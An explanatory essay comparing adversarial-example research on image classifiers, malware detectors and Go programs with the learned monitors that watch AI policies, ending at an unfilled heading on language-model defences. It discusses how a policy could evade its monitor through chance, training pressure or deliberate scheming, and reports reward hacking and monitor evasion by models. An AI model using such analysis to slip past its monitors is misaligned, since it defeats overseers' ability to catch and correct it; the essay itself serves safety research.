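# What adversarial-example research teaches about AI models that evade their monitors

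## Adversarial examples, monitors and the comparison between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen in order to make a machine-learning model err. In the classic case, a researcher alters a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a model that had labelled it correctly now gives a wrong label. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013, mostly in image recognition, and have broken most published defences. Companies that build AI systems now use other AI systems to monitor them for misbehaviour, and many of these monitors are classifiers of the same broad type. A trained model might come to misbehave in ways that its monitor scores as harmless. Such behaviour looks like an adversarial example for the monitor, but how far the comparison holds depends on the details of each research result.

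### What the first experiments found

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took networks that classified images well and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For an image x (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. The length is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate gradient-based search, which produced the chosen label for every image they tried in every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065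 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Random noise of a similar size to an adversarial change has almost no effect. Two small networks classifying handwritten digits made no errors when the experimenters added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but got every image wrong under deliberately chosen changes averaging about 0.06. When the noise was ten times heavier, the digits were hardly readable, yet the networks still got about half of them right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits but a search easily finds.

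Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. Suppose the classifier f gives the input x its true label y. An adversarial example is then x + δ, for some change δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The changes that satisfy the first condition make up the perturbation set, and ε is its size. The formula assumes that a change smaller than ε doesn't alter the correct answer. A slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so if the model's answer changes, the new answer must be a mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), builds this assumption into its definition, which requires that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a human. Recent theoretical work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), makes the same assumption and uses the same panda example.

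Security researchers had found similar weaknesses earlier, in spam filters and malware detectors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen edits got a message past a linear filter and left it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted about 100 structural keywords in a file and turned the counts into a score. The attacker could add keywords, up to a set number, but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. Within those limits, the attack lowered the score as far as it could, because a defender could catch a file that stopped just under the threshold by adjusting the detector slightly. The researchers set the detectors to flag only 0.5% of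 harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector got past it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Neural-network detectors held up better against the plain attack, but much less well when the attack also favoured files that looked like legitimate ones.

So the weakness is not limited to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes the same point about linear classifiers. The PDF experiment is in some ways closer to monitoring than the panda example is, because the file starts out malicious, its exploit must keep working, and the attacker's whole aim is a low score.

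Biggio and colleagues stated their threat model in advance, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker with white-box access knows the target's weights and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs.

### Policies and the monitors that watch them

Here, "the policy" means the trained model that acts or answers, and "the monitor" means the learned classifier that scores the policy's behaviour for misbehaviour. Evasion is any misbehaviour that the monitor scores as harmless, whether or not it was intentional.

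The simplest monitor reads only the policy's commands, file edits and answers. Another kind also reads the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the two across 24 test environments and found that monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and outputs.

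The remaining kind of monitor reads activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. It is usually a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Probes add little computation because the policy computes its activations anyway. The digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes production-ready designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system that describes activations in ordinary language, which a person or another model can read.

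A monitor of this type outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Suppose a policy carries out 10,000 tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 bad cases and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 95 of the bad cases, for a miss rate of 5%, but flag 495 harmless ones, for a false alarm rate of 5%. Reviewers would then have 590 cases to check instead of 179.

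Both rates are averages over the behaviour the developers tested. If the policy's misbehaviour shifts towards kinds that the monitor scores below 0.5, the miss rate can rise towards 100% while the threshold and the false alarm rate stay the same. Biggio and colleagues measured this effect in their PDF detectors by holding the false alarm rate fixed and plotting the miss rate against the number of keywords the attacker could add.

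*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring stack that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning text.

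The same institute's pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as "the degree to which we can tell what an AI system is doing". In 2025 OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two large reinforcement-learning runs. But by November 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), its researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. The later work measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they do write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other.

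### The main system and its helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the general worry in terms of adversarial examples. A main system acts in the world, and helper systems, such as monitors, train it or check it. As far as FAR.AI knows, no machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task has withstood a well-resourced attack. Helpers are machine-learning systems too, and most plans for making the main system safe depend on them. Those plans fail if the main system exploits its helpers.

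Greater capability does not obviously fix this. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. But that adversary got to practise against its victim. The argument depends mostly on the step from "somebody can find an exploit" to "the main system will find one", which FAR.AI splits into ability and incentive. Ability depends on computing resources and on how much the main system knows about the helper. Incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal, because training then rewards fooling the helper. It can also arise if the main system understands its own situation and has long-term aims.

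FAR.AI rated five approaches on this basis, and it calls the ratings subjective:

| Approach | What training aims at | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | A high score from the reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Approval from overseers that AI systems assist | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | A match with demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
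| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | A match with a team of copies of an imitation-trained model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Something else; the tool only checks | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A monitor that only watches a deployed policy belongs in the bottom row. It moves to the top row if its developers put its score into the reward, and part of the way there if they halt training runs or change settings when it raises an alarm. FAR.AI compares this leak into training to researchers overfitting to a test set they consult too often. It proposes isolating any helper that only checks the main system, so that the main system cannot query the helper and none of the helper's results enter training. It also recommends using several kinds of helper, so that one may still work when another fails.

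FAR.AI acknowledges that most research on adversarial examples concerns settings very different from these. Some of the differences favour the defender. For example, a helper that makes mistakes on trivial matters may be good enough, as long as it never approves anything catastrophic.

### Three ways evasion can arise

FAR.AI notes that the adversary might be just the optimisation process that trains the network, although "the main system exploits the helper" sounds like deliberate scheming. There may also be no adversary at all.

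Any imperfect monitor will miss some misbehaviour by chance. Developers can estimate how often from a representative sample, and the rate should hold steady as long as the policy, its tasks and the monitor stay the same. The closest comparison in Szegedy and colleagues' work is the random noise, which did little damage until it was heavy. The number of misses still grows with the number of incidents, so a monitor with a 5% miss rate would miss about fifty in a thousand.

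Training can lead a model to exploit gaps in its monitor without anyone planning it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. If an alarm reduces the reward, training weakens the misbehaviour that the monitor flags, while the misbehaviour it misses can still be rewarded. A similar problem already occurs with reward models, which according to FAR.AI still give erroneously high scores to gibberish, so developers have to penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. The pressure can also be indirect. OpenAI points out that a model might reach high-reward answers more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward ones, even if nobody grades the reasoning. And a company that counts monitoring among its measures of alignment, as OpenAI does in *How we measure alignment* (2026), may come to favour models that the monitor scores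 well, even if that score never enters the reward.

Deliberate evasion requires more of the policy, which has to know or guess that a monitor exists, predict roughly how the monitor will score an action, and have some reason to evade it. FAR.AI expects a one-off final check to be hard to fool in this way, because the policy may know little about the check and cannot practise against it. But a policy can learn about monitors from its training data. The digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports a finding that training on text describing monitors can lead models to evade them.

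These causes can mix, and an incident log may not be enough to tell them apart, but different parts of the adversarial-example literature apply to them. A theorem about how easily a gradient search finds errors may apply to a training process that optimizes against the monitor. It is much less relevant to a policy whose only information about its monitor comes from text, and it does not describe chance gaps.

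The table sets the parts of a standard attack beside their nearest counterparts in monitoring.

| Part | In adversarial-example research | For a policy and its monitor | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A person running a search with a stated goal | The training process, the policy itself, or nothing | Doubtful: it changes with the cause of the evasion |
| Input | An image or file that the attacker edits | The policy's actions, written reasoning or activations | Fair for actions and text; doubtful for activations, which the policy produces as a by-product of its work |
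| Classifier | The model under attack | The monitor, with its threshold | Close |
| Perturbation set | Changes of size at most ε, or additions that keep the malware working | Any behaviour that still does the harm | Doubtful for ε, since there may be no original to stay near; closer for malware |

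## What an evader may change and what counts as success

Researchers who attack image classifiers are usually allowed to change a given image by at most ε, a limit that has no counterpart in monitoring. This limit is part of their threat model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that a threat model should also specify who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, which is a large advantage. Most research on defences assumes that the defender fixes a model first and the attacker then studies it. The order is the same when a policy trains against a fixed monitor.

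### The two problems side by side

An image attacker receives an image x with the correct label y, usually a random draw from a test set, and looks for the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y. Evaluators repeat the search over many images and report how often it makes the classifier err.

A policy has no x. Let b stand for everything it does in the course of one task, m(b) for the monitor's score and t for the alarm threshold. Evasion is then any b for which

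J(b) ≥ j, H(b) = 1 and m(b) < t.

J(b) measures how well the policy does its job, and j is the minimum performance required by its users or its training process. H(b) is 1 if the behaviour does harm and 0 if it doesn't. These conditions don't limit the distance between behaviours, so if the policy could do the same harm in a hundred ways, it may use any of them, however little they resemble one another. The policy has less freedom than the image attacker in one respect, because only a low score for harmful behaviour counts as evasion, while the image attacker can often settle for any wrong label.

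It also matters whether the evader must still do its job. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained adversaries to lower another agent's score in a coin-collecting game. An adversary with no other constraint collected no coins, so every victim scored zero, which revealed nothing about the victims' own weaknesses. Adversaries that had to play rationally did find such weaknesses. A policy that wrecks its own task is in a similar position to the adversary that collected no coins, because training will discourage the behaviour or users will replace the model. In reward hacking, however, the need to do well at the task doesn't constrain the policy, because the misbehaviour itself earns the high score.

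### Few real attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The last column of this table adds the nearest counterpart for a policy.

| What the attacker may submit | Real case | Counterpart for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| An undetectable change to an input that somebody else picked | None found | None obvious |
| Any change that keeps the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Harm that involves one particular document |
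| Any input that a person would take for genuine | A disguise that must fool a face-recognition camera while guards watch | Behaviour that a human reviewer also sees |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware | Any behaviour that does the harm |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks faces | None, because evasion requires harm |

Well over fifty papers on defences had used the ε rule by 2018. Yet Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change. An attacker may prefer to go unnoticed, but if a subtle change fails, an obvious one will often work. A common example in those papers is a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over. Malware authors likewise rewrite their code however they like, provided it still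 works, rather than making a few edits to a random malicious file. A policy has roughly the same freedom.

One experiment in the paper tested how well a defence against small changes protects against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which its developers had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit and failed. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and the pixels near it alone, changed the background without limit, and reduced the model's accuracy under attack to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically found an error within about six tries without access to the model's weights.

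A larger ε would not have solved this, because a perturbation set wide enough to include the background changes would also have included images of other digits. By the same reasoning, a monitor that catches known examples of misbehaviour even after testers reword them may still miss misbehaviour that looks nothing like those examples.

In the simplest attack they consider, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any classifier with a non-zero error rate. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images.

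Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight ordinary errors deserve. He argued that, for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Developers of monitors face a similar trade-off. They should care mainly about the ordinary miss rate if most misses happen by chance, but if training optimizes the model against the monitor, resistance to search may be worth some extra ordinary errors.

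### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Researchers still use the ε rule partly because it makes scoring easy. Every altered image keeps its original label, so a program can count the errors. If the attacker may submit any image, a person has to look at each one and decide what it shows.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on this basis. Defenders submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the model's code and weights and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if the model confidently labels an image "bird" when every human judge agrees that it plainly shows a bicycle, or the reverse. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days would win the main prize.

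This is much closer to monitoring than the ε rule is. A monitor can also abstain, by passing a doubtful case to a human reviewer, and the limit on abstentions works like a cap on false alarms. The cap would have to be far tighter for a monitor, though, because sending a fifth of all harmless behaviour to reviewers would overwhelm them.

Later work on "unrestricted" attacks often requires a starting image again. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) asked for large, visible changes to an image that don't affect how a person reads it. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, found the existing definitions imprecise. Its own definition covers altered versions of an image that the model originally got right, but excludes images that an attacker generates from scratch. A policy's behaviour resembles these generated images. *AI Safety in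 a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported in 2023 that no defence worked against unrestricted attacks outside toy settings.

### "Harmful" has no formula

Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can label almost any such image reliably. H(b), the function that is 1 when behaviour does harm, is much harder to define. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, raised this problem with alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 every time a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Testers need such a function to automate an attack. They also need a version that rises smoothly as the attack gets closer to success, because a score of only 0 or 1 doesn't show whether one failed attempt came closer than another.

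In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this to the missing ε. The correct label for an image depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers needed to limit changes to those that preserve the correct label. The rule that a model should never produce harmful output applies to every input, so it doesn't imply a natural limit.

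Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. These judges are less reliable than humans, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless. People without expertise also struggle, for instance to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target, so a strong attack counts as a failure. And a defence that uses the same judge internally, and blocks every output the judge flags, gets a perfect score by construction.

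Using a judge model that resembles the monitor can badly distort the monitor's measured miss rate. Suppose a policy misbehaves 100 times and its monitor flags 80 of those cases, so the true miss rate is 20%. The developers don't know this rate and use the judge to find the misbehaviour. The judge finds the 80 flagged cases but only 5 of the other 20. The developers then calculate a miss rate of 5 in 85, or about 6%, because their calculation leaves out the 15 cases that both models missed.

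Some misbehaviour is easier to define. Testers can check from records, without a judge, whether an agent altered a file that its instructions put off limits. Deception and deliberately poor work are harder to define because they depend on what the policy knew or could have done.

Carlini accepts that text models may be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text gives an attacker far fewer possibilities than a million continuous pixel values. But Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone could do the same for a language model.

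### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The rules of the board game Go define success exactly, because they decide who won. An attacker also faces no perturbation bound ε and may make any legal move. Attacks on Go programs are therefore the closest well-studied case to a policy that can act freely but must still achieve something.

The attack on KataGo that FAR.AI cites comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights or compute gradients. KataGo stayed fixed.

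Go programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from the adversary's moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions with more search.

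The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then hard-coded a rule to stop KataGo from making such passes, and this adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

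So the researchers ran the attack again on the patched program. The new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, while KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search. It won 95.7% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

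The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later revised the estimate of its training compute from 14% of KataGo's to 10%.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against one of the updated networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary could beat KataGo again, winning 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions, the second was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and the third was a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, while a vision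 transformer can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same, last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
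| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and the adversary's total includes the compute used to train the original adversary it started from. The adversary's extra training took less compute than the transformer's training.

The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. But the defended programs didn't generalise even to close variants of the cyclic attack, which people can counter about as easily as the original.

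*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer defence that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% over 720 games, played from 24 openings that already contained a cyclic pattern. However, they tested it against the original adversary, and it has yet to face one trained against it. Earlier defences also did well against the original adversary before somebody trained a new one on them.

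Tseng and colleagues had no ε, so they needed another way to define robustness, and some of their definitions could be useful for monitors. One is the minimum compute needed to train an adversary to a given win rate. For a monitor, this would be the minimum compute needed to find behaviour that completes the assigned task, does the harm and scores below the threshold. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, since another attack may need less compute. Another definition asks whether a program makes blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. For a monitor, the equivalent would be passing misbehaviour that an ordinary reviewer would catch at once.

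The analogy is weaker in other ways. The Go adversary had one aim and could be bad at everything else, whereas a policy has to stay useful. The adversary could also query its victim freely throughout a long training run, but the number of attempts an evader gets varies widely between deployments.

### Does a failed attack rule out accidents?

Most developers worry about accidental failures as well as deliberate ones, and Carlini's talk gives a reason to study adversaries for both. Carlini argues that if someone who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, it won't happen by chance either. Brown and colleagues similarly expected a model that never made a confident mistake to be safe from accidents as well as attacks.

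The argument assumes that the adversary can produce every behaviour the policy might produce, and that the monitor catches every harmful behaviour the adversary can produce. If both assumptions hold, the monitor also catches every harmful behaviour the policy might produce.

P often lies partly outside A. An attacker who may only make small changes to known examples covers very little of what a policy might do, and a certificate for a perturbation set has the same gap. A classifier could resist every small change to the images it gets right and still mislabel other ordinary images, and Gilmer and colleagues' attack exploits such errors without changing any image. The bird-or-bicycle contest avoids this gap by letting attackers submit any image. Probes raise a further difficulty because testers who write examples of misbehaviour control the text, but the probe reads activations, which training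 can change in ways that no choice of text would reproduce.

The argument also requires that the adversary be unable to succeed, but a test can show only that it failed on that occasion. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the intermediate Go programs looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. The risk that a search for attacks is too weak is probably greater for language models. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues reported that human attackers still found worst cases that automated methods missed.

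Even a competent search is weak evidence if the judge scoring its results can't recognise the harm, or if the developers change the monitor afterwards. The claim that a model "cannot" evade its monitor is also rarely literally true. A thousand independent failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the monitor would miss 300 of 100,000 incidents.

Conversely, an adversary's success doesn't imply that an accident is likely. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its cyclic weakness before they did. The random-noise experiments on image classifiers also support this. A successful attack on a monitor therefore proves that a gap exists but is little evidence of how often a policy would find it by chance.

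Training that rewards a low monitor score differs from chance because it searches for ways to lower that score. Carlini's argument covers such training only if the testers' search finds everything the training could find, and more compute doesn't guarantee that. KataGo's training used roughly ten times as much compute as the cyclic adversary's but never corrected the weakness the adversary exploited, because it rarely, if ever, reached the positions that exposed it. A well-funded team of testers could miss a gap in a monitor for the same reason, and a policy's training could still find it.

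## A decade of broken defences and what it says about testing monitors

Researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples normally attack it themselves before publishing. They usually measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack. Since 2016, other researchers have repeatedly attacked the same defences more carefully and found them far weaker than reported. Developers who test a monitor rely on the same kind of evidence, because they judge the monitor largely by whether their own attempts to evade it fail.

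### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, described a defence that seemed to stop almost every attack. It uses two networks of the same size. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one". Both compute a raw score z for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the formula

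pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the "temperature", and a high T makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation uses a high T during training, such as 100, and then sets it to 1 when the second network is deployed.

The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Attackers follow the network's gradients, and Papernot and colleagues explained that the defence shrank these by a factor of up to 10³⁰ by making the network smoother.

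Defensive distillation lasted less than a year as a defence. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack and made the defended network give a wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented new attacks that succeeded every time on both the digits and CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on an undefended network, the changes had to be only a little larger for digits (an average length of 2.2 instead of 1.76), but nearly twice as large for CIFAR-10.

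The earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. A network trained at T = 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division by T. At T = 1, the scores are no longer scaled down. Suppose a wrong class trails the right one by 5 points in an ordinary network, which gives it a probability of about 0.7%. In the distilled network it trails by 500 points, and its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner showed that restoring the division by T is enough to make Szegedy and colleagues' original attack work.

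So the adversarial examples were there all along, and the defence had only stopped the search from finding them. Even experienced attackers can't always tell why a search fails. Another early attack still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded to failures like this by testing defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to see whether better tests had led to better defences. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack.

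Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences using only techniques that were already well known. They contacted the team behind each defence, and all but one team replied and confirmed the results. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the defences on CIFAR-10. One of the six includes adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against its current version.

| Defence | Original test | Stronger attack | Weakness of the original test |
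|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | It relied on gradients that are useless even a short distance away |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic in the code spoiled the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | The attack stopped too early |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | The attack did not average over the defence's random choices |
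| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | It averaged the results of failed attacks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | The attack pursued the wrong goal |

Breaking the ensemble defence took little insight into how it worked. The original attack took ten steps. Making each step three times larger cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times from different starting points brought it to 7%. A different type of attack, repeated a few times on the images that had withstood the earlier attacks, brought it to zero.

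Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to fault, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. This defence adds a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector must agree, or the system rejects the image. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the class the classifier chose could affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised only that detector's score. Testers of monitors could make a similar mistake, for instance by training an adversary to make its transcripts look innocent in general when only the monitor's score on harmful behaviour counts.

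Some of the defences kept part of their robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that the ideas behind them were worthless. But some were less robust than they would have been without their new component. Adversarial training alone gives the type of network used in ME-Net a robust accuracy of over 40%. Combining it with ME-Net gave 50% in the original test but only 32% under the stronger attack. The original test was too weak to show that adding ME-Net made adversarial training less effective.

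### A defence that one character broke

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence accepted in 2024 by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The defended model had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack on some of these images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that makes a model more accurate must be going the wrong way, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

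Carlini did not name the paper in the talk, but the conference, the year and the odd rise in accuracy all match a defence called Sabre. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes that case at greater length. In this account, a different one-line change to the code reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then added a component that their paper had not described, and Carlini broke the new version by changing another line. They then changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke that version by disabling one of them.

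Readers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which forces the model to give the same answer every time. With ten classes, that answer will be right about 10% of the time. The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, so the attack it used was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. The reviewers still accepted it. Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences.

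### The best image classifiers

To judge the field fairly, Carlini's talk covers its best papers as well as its worst. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, has evaluated more than 120 models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In a large study, AutoAttack gave more accurate results than the original papers' tests for almost every defence. RobustBench generally leaves out defences that use randomness or run their own search on each input, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

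As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The model dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. An older copy of the leaderboard, which Carlini used in a test question for language models, lists a 2023 model at the top, with 71.07%. Progress had looked roughly linear up to 2020, and Carlini says extending that line would have predicted about 90% by 2024.

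The leading model labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* (2026). The hardened model therefore makes about eleven times as many errors when nobody is attacking it. *VanillaBench* also finds that a hardened model is substantially less accurate than an ordinary one with the same architecture. In a monitor, some of these extra errors would be false alarms.

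The second-placed model shows why even a good standard test is not enough. Its developers added a component called MeanSparse to the top model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, an apparent gain of about a point and a half. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the top model's accuracy. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and it records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

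These figures are an improvement on an undefended network, whose robust accuracy is close to zero. But in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini pointed out that 70% robust accuracy means an attacker has to try about four times. If the attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 76% of the time.

### Twelve defences for language models

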